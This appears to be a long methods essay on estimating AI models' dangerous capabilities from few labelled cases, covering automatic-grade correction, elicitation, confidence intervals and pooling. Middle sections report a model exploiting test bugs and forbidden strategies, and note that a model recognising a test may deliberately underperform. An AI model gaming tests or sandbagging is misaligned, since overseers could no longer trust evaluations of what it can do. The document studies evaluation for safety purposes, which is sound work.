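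They also cut the agents off from the internet so that they could not look up the source papers. Web access can undermine a comparison between models. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on SecureBio's niche-knowledge test from 61.6 to 59.2 percent because the model had been able to search the web and the models it was compared with had not. Even without internet access, a model may remember the source papers from training. The design gives some protection against this because the agent has to calculate its answer from the data provided, so remembering a paper's main conclusion may not be enough. The best score of about 50 percent also suggests that the models were not simply reciting answers, though memory may have helped with some of them.

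Relying on published data also limits what the test covers. Of its 56 problems about viruses, 37 concern coronaviruses or influenza A, which scientists have studied heavily. An unfamiliar threat would have far less published data, so the test covers least the area that evaluators of novel threats most need it to cover. The authors also chose kinds of problems that AI agents had struggled with before, so the scores understate how well agents would do on ordinary problems in the field.

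Evaluators can combine the two approaches by adding a few unpublished cases to a larger published set and comparing the scores. OpenAI's protein experiments allow a rough comparison of this kind. When GPT-6.2 wrote new sequences for small proteins that were already known, 109 of 189 (58 percent) attached to their targets. For three unpublished protein shapes, only 14 of 107 (13 percent) did. The model may have remembered the known proteins, but the unpublished shapes may also have been harder, since success rates for the known proteins ranged from 14 to 85 percent depending on the target. OpenAI's evidence against memorisation is that two of the model's sequences for the same unpublished shape differed at 44 positions, yet both showed signs of attaching, so the model is unlikely to have memorised a single answer. To separate memory from difficulty, evaluators would need published and unpublished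 cases that are about equally hard.

### Using automatic grades without trusting them

In the twelve-case example, a computer program has graded 300 further cases of the new task. Nobody knows how accurate the program is, but evaluators can find out by running it on the 12 cases that experts have labelled. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for combining a few trustworthy results with many machine predictions. To estimate a success rate, it works like this:

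1. Average the automatic grades on the unlabelled cases. The program passes 120 of 300, or 0.40.
2. On the labelled cases, subtract the program's grade from the experts' verdict and average the differences. The program passes 5 of the 12, the 3 that the experts passed and 2 that they failed. The average difference is −2/12, or −0.167.
3. Add the two figures. The corrected estimate is 0.40 − 0.167, or about 0.23.

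The program's grades are too high, and the labelled cases show by how much. The method does not assume that these grades are accurate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor automatic grades leave the estimate unbiased but no more precise.

Precision is measured by the standard error, which is roughly how far chance in the choice of cases would typically move the estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the variance, the square of the standard error, has two parts. The 300 automatic grades contribute 0.40 × 0.60 / 300, or 0.0008. The correction contributes much more, because ten of the 12 differences are 0 and two are −1, which gives a variance of 0.152, or 0.0126 after dividing by 12. The standard error is the square root of the total, 0.116, compared with 0.131 for the experts' labels alone.

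| Method | Estimated success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' 12 labels only | 0.25 | 0.131 |
| 300 automatic grades, uncorrected | 0.40 | 0.028 |
| Automatic grades, corrected | 0.23 | 0.116 |
| Automatic grades at half weight, corrected | 0.24 | 0.098 |

The uncorrected grades look by far the most precise, but they measure the wrong quantity, which is how often the program passes an answer. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who treat automatic grades as true labels will plan studies that are too small.

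The full correction gives a modest gain, about the same as three more expert labels would. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from measuring the program's errors on only 12 cases. Even with a million automatic grades, the standard error would fall only to 0.112.

Evaluators can do better by giving the program's grades less weight. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) multiply the automatic grades by a weight, where 0 means using only the experts' labels and 1 means using the grades in full. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight. In the example, a weight of one half, chosen before seeing the data, gives a standard error of 0.098, about what 21 expert labels would give. PPI++ chooses the weight from the data, but 12 cases are too few to do this reliably, and doing so could make the result look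 more precise than it is.

Changing a single automatic grade could make the estimate less precise with the program's grades at full weight than with the expert labels alone. If the program had also failed one of the three answers that experts passed, the corrected estimate would rise to 0.32 and its standard error to 0.151. At half weight, the standard error would be 0.121, still slightly better than with the labels alone.

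When an automatic judge is no more accurate than the model it is grading, which is likely for the newest models, no correction method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. This argument comes from a paper subtitled "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data", cited in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025).

Some recent work focuses on very small sets of labels. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) cites a 2025 conference paper, *Regression for the Mean*, that uses regression to combine automatic grades with a few labels. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents a software library that calculates corrected averages, and notes that other researchers have developed resampling procedures for small samples. Evaluators with 12 labels can use them more efficiently with better statistics, but they will usually learn more by collecting another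 12.

The correction also depends on how evaluators obtained the labels. They should choose the 12 labelled cases at random from the same pool as the 300. If they pick the cases experts find easiest to judge, the program may make more mistakes on the rest than the correction allows for. They must not tune the program to agree with the experts on those 12 cases, because its errors there would then be smaller than elsewhere. They also should not use early results to choose which cases to label next, unless they use a method designed for that. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops one for ranking models, and notes that most earlier work assumes a selection that does not depend on previous results. Because the method corrects the program's grades towards the experts' verdicts, it cannot remove the experts' own mistakes. If one of their three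 passes was wrong, changing it to a fail would lower the corrected estimate from 0.23 to 0.15.

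## Finding the model's best performance without using up the test cases

Even perfect grading shows only how well a model did under the test conditions. "Elicitation" means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. It takes many trial runs, which is a problem for evaluators who have only 12 labelled cases.

### Why a capable model may score badly

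A model's score depends a great deal on the scaffold, the software that organises how the model plans, uses tools and checks its work. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on the same 139 general-assistant questions. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds. This difference excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and falls to 14 points if they are counted as failures. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by at most 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, which may explain part of the gap.

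A model may also run out of computing time, because evaluators usually limit the number of tokens (fragments of text) it can read and write. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with limits roughly ten to a thousand times the usual ones. Scores on tests of mathematics, expert knowledge and cyberattacks kept rising well past the usual limits. Newer models generally reached higher scores at the large limits, so a small fixed limit may understate each new generation by more than the last. The paper recommends reporting scores across a range of computing budgets, which indicates what attackers with different amounts of money could do.

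McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In some runs, the model learned after each submission whether it was right. Such feedback is realistic for a cyberattack, where an attacker can often see whether an attempt worked, but someone planning a laboratory experiment might wait weeks to find out. Allowing hundreds of submissions per problem also requires automatic grading. On a task that only experts can grade, evaluators can raise the token limit, but the experts can grade only a few final answers.

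Changing the prompt or instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had run on the same scaffold. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Evaluators therefore have to check how a model reached its answer, as well as whether the answer is right.

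The amount of elicitation effort needed depends on the attacker in the threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that elicitation should reflect the resources available to such attackers, but criticises the developer for not saying what resources it assumes they have. In the twelve-case example, the evaluators should at least give the model the software and computing time that the technician in their threat model could afford.

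### Refusals and SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Switching off a developer's filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so SecureBio also asks developers for a version without safety training. Evaluators call a version with neither safeguard "railfree".

SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's filters off, as well as a railfree version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the best result on each knowledge test, shown here beside SecureBio's April 2026 scores for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5.

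| Knowledge test | GPT-5.6 Sol, best result | GPT-5.5, pre-release |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 53.5 percent | 52.0 percent |
| Molecular biology | 60.0 percent | 56.2 percent |
| Human pathogens | 68.4 percent | 64.7 percent |
| Niche biology | 68.3 percent | 53.2 percent |

The large gain on niche biology partly reflects the choice of comparison. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 59.7 percent on that test, 6.5 points above the pre-release figure. Two measurements of the same generation of model therefore differed by almost as much as the 8.6 points separating it from GPT-5.6 Sol.

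Refusals mattered more on tasks for agents. The launch version refused the DNA-screening task, according to SecureBio, so evaluators with no other version would have recorded no successes. The railfree version set a new record. On most attempts, it identified a known method that evades one commercial screening system but would be inconvenient to use in practice. On another task, in which an agent must rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82 percent of the tools' published performance on average, and the railfree version recovered 85 percent. Testing a railfree version is the most direct way to find out whether refusals are hiding an ability.

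Without a railfree version, evaluators can score only the questions that a model answers, which may leave very few. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of the human-pathogen test and still outscored GPT-5.5 on the rest, but the comparison is weak because the questions it answered may have been easier than the ones it refused. Refusals can also be hard to classify. GPT-5.5's responses included a refusal in every run of one protein-design task, but some then offered an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements. SecureBio excludes such runs from its refusal-corrected scores, so the correction can discard evidence of ability.

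SecureBio also tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards after the model's limited release. The model refused 66 percent of high-risk requests, compared with more than 90 percent for the best-protected models, and answered 99 percent of safe requests. Because it did not refuse about a third of the high-risk requests, its ability without safeguards is relevant even to the released version.

A model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model can recognise the test cases, its failure to show a hazardous capability is weaker evidence of safety, and adding more cases it can recognise does not strengthen that evidence.

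### Twelve cases cannot both tune and test

Evaluators find a good set-up by trying several and keeping the one that works best. If they do this on the test cases, the best score will be too high, because it partly reflects luck on those cases. A case they put in the prompt as a worked example cannot test the model, since the prompt contains its answer.

Suppose the model has a 25 percent chance of solving each of the 12 problems, whichever set-up the evaluators use, and that all the results are independent. The best score will still rise, on average, with the number of set-ups they try, even though none is better than the others.

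| Set-ups tried | Expected best score | Chance that the best score is at least 6 out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 percent | 5 percent |
| 3 | 36 percent | 15 percent |
| 10 | 45 percent | 43 percent |
| 30 | 52 percent | 81 percent |

If the evaluators tried 30 set-ups on the same 12 cases and reported the best score, a model with a true success rate of 25 percent would probably score at least 50 percent, the level that would worry them. In practice the inflation would usually be smaller, because some problems are hard under every set-up. Some set-ups are also better than others, but 12 cases are too few to show how much of the best set-up's lead is luck.

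*ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares 66 AI models that analyse genetic sequences and avoids the problem by averaging each model's scores over several settings. Averaging makes the comparison fairer but can understate what a determined attacker would achieve with the best setting.

Even after evaluators select the best of many set-ups, a verified success under the thirtieth still proves that the model can solve the problem, provided that nobody put hints about the answer in the prompt. Evaluators may also want to know how many problems the model solves under at least one of ten set-ups, which would be about 11 of the 12 under the same assumptions. This is a fair estimate of what an attacker could do with ten tries and a way to recognise success, but not of the model's success rate on a single try.

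To measure the success rate of a tuned set-up, evaluators need to tune and test it on different cases. This is easy with plenty of data. In one OpenAI test, the model could learn from 5,000 labelled biological sequences before making predictions about another 1,000. But splitting 12 cases in half would leave only six for the test, and the standard error would be about 1.4 times as large as with all 12.

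The easiest remedy is to tune on related tasks and leave the target cases untouched. The five related tasks in the example have 400 cases between them. Choosing the best of ten equally good set-ups would inflate the combined score on those cases by less than four points, and would not inflate the score on the 12 target cases. The inflation on the related cases still matters if evaluators later pool those results with the new task's. The best set-up for the related tasks may also not suit the new one, particularly if the new task needs a tool that the others do not. The score would then fairly measure the chosen set-up but understate the model's best performance.

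Evaluators can instead use cross-validation, which rotates the cases between choosing a set-up and testing it. They divide the 12 cases into four groups of three, choose the set-up that does best on nine cases, and record how it does on the other three. They repeat this until every group has served as the test. All 12 cases then count towards the score, but evaluators may choose different set-ups in different rounds, so the score describes the method of choosing rather than any one set-up. They must also list the set-ups in advance, because cross-validation cannot correct the score if someone has read all 12 problems and revised the prompt to suit them.

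Rotation also takes a lot of experts' time. Each set-up produces new answers for them to judge, so comparing ten set-ups on 12 cases requires 120 verdicts. With tuning on related tasks, experts judge only the final run on the new task, which requires 12 verdicts.

Writing new cases gives the cleanest test, since evaluators can then tune freely on the original 12. But experts have to write and check the new problems, which may be easier or harder than the old ones. SecureBio keeps a private set of tasks for each of its evaluations and regularly compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the rest. It also gives developers only summary results, so they cannot optimise a model for particular tasks.

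With 12 cases, tuning on related tasks is usually the best choice, and the evaluators in the example do this. They fix the set-up before the model sees any of the 12 problems, so its score of 3 out of 12 needs no correction for selection. If the related tasks proved a poor guide, the evaluators could tune on some of the 300 cases that a computer program has graded. Those cases belong to the same task, but tuning on them might favour set-ups that exploit the program's mistakes. The evaluators would also have to exclude the cases they tuned on from the corrected estimate.

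### A few examples or further training

Evaluators can show a model how to do a task in two ways. In few-shot prompting, they put a few solved problems in the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on a set of examples, which changes its internal settings, or weights. Fine-tuning usually needs many more examples, as well as access to the weights or to a training service run by the developer.

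The two methods provide evidence about different attackers. If three solved examples greatly improve a model's score, the model probably had most of the ability already, and anyone who could find or write three examples could bring it out. If only fine-tuning on thousands of examples helps, an attacker would need the data, some technical skill and the right kind of access. The most worrying result would be a large improvement on the target task after fine-tuning only on related, harmless tasks, because the attacker would need no examples of the dangerous task.

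With 12 cases, evaluators can test few-shot prompting by drawing the worked examples for each problem from the other 11. They should not fine-tune on the 12 cases and then test on them, because the model could memorise the answers, but they can fine-tune on the 400 related cases. They should also use the related tasks to measure how quickly performance improves with more examples, since a difference of one or two successes out of 12 could easily be chance.

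Biological foundation models learn from genetic or protein sequences rather than ordinary text, and some developers leave data about certain viruses out of training to limit misuse. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that further training on a virus's close relatives could readily restore some of the missing knowledge about that virus, while training on only more distant relatives restored much less. On a separate prediction task, a few dozen labelled examples were enough to reveal a modest ability that the model already had. This is good evidence that leaving data out is not a sufficient safeguard on its own. But the study tested only one filtered model, and the paper describes the abilities it found as limited and not easy to exploit for harm.

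Ye and colleagues also found that models perform worse on unfamiliar viruses. They tested 66 models on classifying viruses and predicting which hosts each virus infects. Accuracy was lower for viruses from groups missing from the training data, and for most models it was lower still for viruses discovered after the training data ended. Diverse training data helped more than a larger model did. The results are only indirect evidence about danger, because the tasks measure recognition rather than the ability to design anything. But they suggest that a model's success with a well-studied virus is a poor guide to its performance on a new one.

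How evaluators divide their cases therefore matters as well as how many they have. Ye and colleagues note that a random split can put near-identical sequences in both the training and test data, which makes a model look better at handling new material than it is. The same can happen with 12 cases, so if three come from the same experiment, evaluators should use all three for tuning or all three for testing.

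## Estimating a success rate from a handful of cases

The evaluators in the twelve-case example fixed the model's set-up in advance, so they can take its score of 3 out of 12 at face value. The simplest estimate of its true success rate is 25 percent. A true rate of 50 percent would worry them, so they need to know whether a model that solves half of all such problems could plausibly have scored only 3.

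### Why the usual margin of error is too narrow

Researchers often express this uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval. If they repeated the evaluation many times with fresh problems and calculated a new interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals should contain the true rate. The textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

*0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 12) = 0.25 ± 0.245*

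This interval runs from 0.5 to 49.5 percent, so it just excludes the rate that would worry the evaluators. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using this method on small tests. The method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell-shaped curve. Twelve results are too few for that, because only 13 scores are possible and their probabilities are lopsided when the true rate is low.

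The method also calculates the standard error from the wrong success rate. The standard error is 12.5 points for a model that solves 25 percent of problems, but 14.4 points for one that solves 50 percent. A score of 25 percent is therefore 1.73 standard errors below 50 percent, not 2.

The "exact" interval avoids both problems by using the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes. Its upper end is the true rate at which a model would solve 3 or fewer of 12 problems 2.5 percent of the time. Its lower end is the rate at which a model would solve 3 or more 2.5 percent of the time. The interval runs from 5.5 to 57.2 percent. It includes 50 percent because a model with that true rate would score 3 or fewer about 7 percent of the time, which is above the 2.5 percent cutoff.

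| Method | 95 percent interval for 3 out of 12 | Includes 50 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook, dividing by 12 | 0.5 to 49.5 percent | No |
| Textbook, dividing by 11 | −0.6 to 50.6 percent | Yes |
| Wilson | 8.9 to 53.2 percent | Yes |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 9.1 to 53.8 percent | Yes |
| Exact | 5.5 to 57.2 percent | Yes |

Even the textbook method can give two different intervals for these 12 cases, and a safety conclusion should not depend on which one is used. Statisticians often divide by one less than the number of cases, here 11, when they estimate variation from a sample. This gives the standard error of 0.131 used earlier to assess the automatic grades, and it widens the interval to include 50 percent and some impossible negative rates.

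Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 sets of results, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. With 12 questions and a true rate of 25 percent, such intervals contain the true rate 83 percent of the time.

They recommend the Wilson interval, which adjusts the standard error for each possible true rate, or a Bayesian interval. Both performed well on average in the simulations, while the exact interval was wider than necessary. But the Wilson and Bayesian intervals can perform poorly at particular rates. At a true rate of 25 percent with 12 cases, they contain the truth about 91 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the exact interval. Evaluators who want to claim that a model is below a danger line have good reason to use the exact interval despite its extra width, because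 its coverage never falls below 95 percent. In the example, all three intervals include 50 percent, so the evaluators cannot rule out that rate.

### What a prior adds

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a description of how plausible each success rate was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible. In the notation of the beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a proportion, this is Beta(1, 1). Updating it takes only addition:

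*Beta(1 + 3 successes, 1 + 9 failures) = Beta(4, 10)*

The prior has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the results. The average of the updated distribution is 4/14, or 29 percent, and 95 percent of its probability lies between 9.1 and 53.8 percent.

Unlike a confidence interval, this distribution gives the probability that the model's true success rate is above the threshold. With the uniform prior, that probability is 4.6 percent for a threshold of 50 percent. The 95 percent credible interval still includes 50 percent because it leaves out only 2.5 percent of the probability at each end.

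With so few cases, the result depends heavily on the prior. The probability of a rate above 50 percent would be 9.5 percent under a prior equivalent to five successes and five failures, but less than 0.1 percent under one equivalent to one success and nine failures. Nobody could tell from the 12 cases which prior was right. Evaluators can learn a prior from results on related tasks, but they should also report the result under the uniform prior, so that readers can see how much of the reassurance comes from the new task.

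More cases would make the estimate depend less on the prior and the method. If the model went on to solve 6 out of 24 cases, the exact interval would run from 9.8 to 46.7 percent and exclude the threshold for concern.

### More runs or more cases

Running the model ten times on each of the 12 problems would produce 120 results, but they would not be worth 120 cases. Two runs on the same problem tend to have the same outcome, because some problems are easy for the model and others are hard. The strength of this tendency is the intraclass correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if runs on the same problem are no more alike than runs on different problems, and 1 if the model always solves or always fails each problem. For *n* problems with *r* runs each, the results are worth this many independent cases:

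*n × r / (1 + (r − 1) × ρ)*

Suppose ρ is 0.5.

| Design | Results | Worth in independent cases |
|---|---|---|
| 12 problems, 1 run each | 12 | 12 |
| 12 problems, 10 runs each | 120 | 22 |
| 1 problem, 120 runs | 120 | 2 |
| 120 problems, 1 run each | 120 | 120 |

Even with unlimited runs, the 12 problems would give no more information about the success rate than 24 independent cases. If only experts can judge the answers, 120 results need 120 expert judgments whether they come from repeat runs or new problems, so new problems are a much better use of the experts' time.

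A score of 3 out of 12 could come from a model that always solves three of the problems and never solves the rest, or from one that solves every problem a quarter of the time. An attacker who can retry would eventually get every answer from the second model. Running each problem a few times would distinguish the two models.

The same arithmetic applies to different problems that share a source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied a mathematics test in which each template produces many variants of one question. Chance typically moved a model's score by 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from only 10. Ordinary 95 percent intervals did not widen to reflect this and contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

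Drawing problems from the same source reduces precision less when those problems vary more. On a software test drawn from 12 code repositories, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as precise an estimate as 26 tasks chosen at random. Evaluators therefore need to estimate ρ for their own kind of problem. A test with only a few sources contains too little information about how sources differ to estimate it reliably. Qiu instead used the results of 10 earlier systems on the same software test. For samples from at least two repositories, these results predicted the typical loss of precision for other systems to within 3 percent.

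By the same formula, the 21 results from seven academics in OpenAI's Bio-Probe evaluation would be equivalent to about 13 independent cases if ρ were 0.3 for results from the same academic.

### Twenty runs on one simulated network

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, show how little a few runs can settle. The institute built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then tested a later checkpoint, a version of the model saved further on in its development. It finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

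The success rate doubled, but chance could easily explain the difference. If the two checkpoints were equally good, ten runs of each would differ by at least this much, in either direction, about 37 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37).

The p-value of 0.37 is not the probability that the checkpoints are equally good. Bowyer and colleagues also note that Fisher's test is very conservative with small samples. With a uniform prior on each checkpoint's success rate, the probability that the later one has the higher rate on this network is about 90 percent. The later checkpoint is therefore probably better, but a 95 percent interval for the size of the improvement would still include zero.

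All the runs were on one network, as in AISI's later Zero Energy test, so even another thousand would reveal little about performance on other networks. A result from a second simulation, Cooling Tower, is more informative than another ten runs on the first. The earlier checkpoint could not complete Cooling Tower, while the later one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The improvement therefore appeared on both networks, though two is still a very small sample.

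AISI also gets more information from each run by counting completed steps. The first checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. A model that gets stuck early never attempts the later steps, so the 32 steps are not separate cases. In Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, the earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure was little evidence about its ability to attack the equipment.

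When two models attempt many tasks, evaluators can compare them task by task, which partly cancels out differences in task difficulty. Bowyer and colleagues found that a Bayesian method designed for paired results gave more reliable intervals on small tests than the non-Bayesian methods they tried. Close results can still be inconclusive. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent on one set of AISI's cyber tasks, and that its gap with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was within the margin of error.

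### Time horizons at the edge of the test

METR summarises results on many tasks as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model should complete half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

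*chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log h − log t)))*

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete a task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* describes how sharply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is one half when *t* equals *h*.

The estimate is most reliable when the test includes many tasks on both sides of the horizon. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, and only 5 of the 228 are that long. If a model solved all 5, the exact interval for its success rate on such tasks would run from 48 to 100 percent, so we could not be confident that it solves more than half of them. The curve is also fitted to the shorter tasks, but using them requires assuming that success continues to decline with length in the same way.

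METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how unstable the horizon becomes. They ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. Even the lowest estimate had a 95 percent interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work), because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. It sensibly based this judgment on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, because the horizon estimates were too uncertain.

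AISI has the same difficulty with its own time horizons for cyberattacks. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI uses an 80 percent success rate as its standard, but the exact confidence interval for 6 out of 6 starts at 54 percent. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because, without the limit, models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. The restricted figure is useful for comparing releases, but it understates what an attacker with more computing time could achieve.

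Time horizon estimates are more stable when a test has enough hard tasks. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, it recalculated the horizons of 14 models, and the new estimates generally fell within the old intervals (METR, 2026). The shortage of long tasks mainly affects estimates for the newest models, which are usually the ones evaluators most need to assess.

METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) in November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new test includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One of them required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The longer tasks address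 the gap in the old test, but people have to judge the results of the open-ended ones, so METR is likely to have too few human judgements, as evaluators in biology do. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for its tests in September and used five tasks.

### Multiplying the stages of a long task

Evaluators can learn more from a long task by breaking it into stages. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers proposed testing each stage, or milestone, separately, with the earlier stages already complete. Multiplying the success rates then gives an estimate for the whole task.

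Testing each stage of a task separately greatly reduces the number of runs needed to study a rare success. If a task has two stages and a model completes each 5 percent of the time, it completes both about once in 400 attempts. A hundred attempts at the whole task would probably produce no successes. A hundred attempts at each stage would produce about five successes per stage, and the resulting estimate would have less than a ninth of the variance of the whole-task estimate.

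A model's success rate on a whole task depends on how its successes at the separate stages are related. Suppose a model completes each of five stages on 80 percent of problems when it starts from a prepared position. If success at one stage is unrelated to success at the others, it completes the whole task on 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, of problems. But the same five rates allow anything from 0 percent, if it fails each stage on a different fifth of the problems, to 80 percent, if it fails every stage on the same fifth.

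In the twelve-case example, the model solved 3 of the 12 ordinary problems but none of their harder end-to-end versions, for which the experts did not supply the steps. Suppose it had also completed each of five stages 80 percent of the time when they were tested separately. If the stages were independent, it should have solved about four of the 12 end-to-end versions, and the chance of solving none would be under 1 percent. The evaluators would have to conclude that the stages were related, or that each stage was easier from a prepared start than from the model's own earlier work.

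DeepMind's method avoids the first problem when evaluators measure each stage only after success at the previous ones. Multiplying the stages' success rates then gives the correct overall rate, if the starting positions resemble those the model would reach on its own. Critics later tried the method on ten computer tasks and found that this condition matters. On one task, the model completed the whole sequence 1 percent of the time, but starting the second stage from a human-written solution raised the estimate to 4.3 percent.

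A more serious weakness is that a model may not follow the planned stages. The estimates were mostly accurate when the critics required every milestone in order, but when they counted any correct final answer, the method usually underestimated the success rate. On seven of the ten tasks, the true rate lay outside the 97.5 percent interval. The models had skipped stages, guessed, or found routes the designers had not anticipated. Underestimates are dangerous in a safety test because they make a capable model look less capable.

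DeepMind used another method, expert best-of-N, for stages that the model never completed. The model proposes several next actions, and an expert reads them from most to least probable and picks the first that looks useful. Picking the action at position *i* counts as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help and multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)).

The critics pointed out that this halves the estimate even when the expert accepts the model's first choice. Ten trivial steps would reduce it to 1 in 1,024, although the model might complete all ten almost every time without help. The count of bits can still show roughly how much guidance a model needed, but evaluators should not report it as a success rate. They should treat both methods as early attempts at an unsolved problem. Stages help evaluators find where a model fails, but the success rate should come from attempts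 at the whole task wherever possible.

### When to stop a test early

Evaluators may want to stop before they have run every case, to save money or experts' time. If they only want to know whether the model can do the task at all, they can stop at the first verified success. But they should not use the results up to that point to estimate its success rate, because stopping at a success biases the estimate upward. If evaluators always ran cases until the first success, a model with a true rate of 25 percent would appear, on average, to have a rate of about 46 percent.

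*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from AISI that stops an evaluation once the Bayesian interval for the success rate is narrow enough. In the main tests, ten runs were planned on each of about 200 problems, and the software stopped once the 97 percent interval was less than five percentage points wide or had almost stopped narrowing. Across nine settings, this cut the number of runs by 57 to 97 percent, and the average score differed from that of the full test by less than one point.

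If a model almost never succeeds, the interval can become narrow before the first success appears. The software therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is when the measured rate is below 1 percent. Pilditch also warns that a narrow interval may miss the true rate. In one simulation, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94 percent of the time did so only about 80 percent of the time. The evaluators must also run the problems in random order, since stopping after the easy ones would inflate the score.

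A test with 12 cases would never be precise enough to trigger such a rule. At a success rate of 25 percent, an interval five percentage points wide would require about 1,400 independent cases. The software can also stop repeating a single problem once its result is clear, which is more useful here because it frees experts to label new problems.

Evaluators could instead stop as soon as the results seem to settle the decision. Suppose they update the uniform prior after each case and clear the model once the probability of a rate above 50 percent falls below 5 percent. They would clear it after no successes in 4 cases, 1 in 7, 2 in 10 or 3 in 12. A model with a true rate of exactly 50 percent would pass 13 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent if they checked only once, after all 12 cases.

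Bayesian statisticians rightly reply that the same prior and results give the same probability, whatever made the evaluators stop, and Pilditch relies on this principle. But a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how often the procedure would clear a dangerous one, and repeated checks nearly double that risk here. The evaluators should therefore choose the stopping rule before the first case and calculate its error rate at the threshold for concern. With only 12 cases, they would do better to grade them all before deciding.

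## Pooling data from related tasks

After grading all 12 cases, the evaluators have an exact interval from 5.5 to 57.2 percent. The package described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) would not produce even that, because it reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. But the evaluators also have 400 labelled cases from five related tasks, on which the model's success rates ranged from 30 to 60 percent. How far those cases can narrow the interval depends on what the evaluators assume about how the tasks are related.

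### Ignore, merge or partly pool

The evaluators could ignore the related tasks, which avoids any assumption about them but leaves the interval as wide as before. They could instead merge all the tasks into one set of 412 cases, of which the model solved 183 (44 percent). The merged interval is narrow because it describes the average success rate across this mixture of cases rather than the success rate on the new task. The new task supplies only 3 percent of the cases, so the merged score contains almost no information about it. The score would have been 43.7 percent if the model had failed all 12 new problems and 46.6 percent if it had solved them all. The merged interval also excludes 50 percent, although the model solved 60 percent of task A.

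Partial pooling estimates a separate success rate for each task but pulls each estimate towards the group average, most strongly for tasks with few cases.

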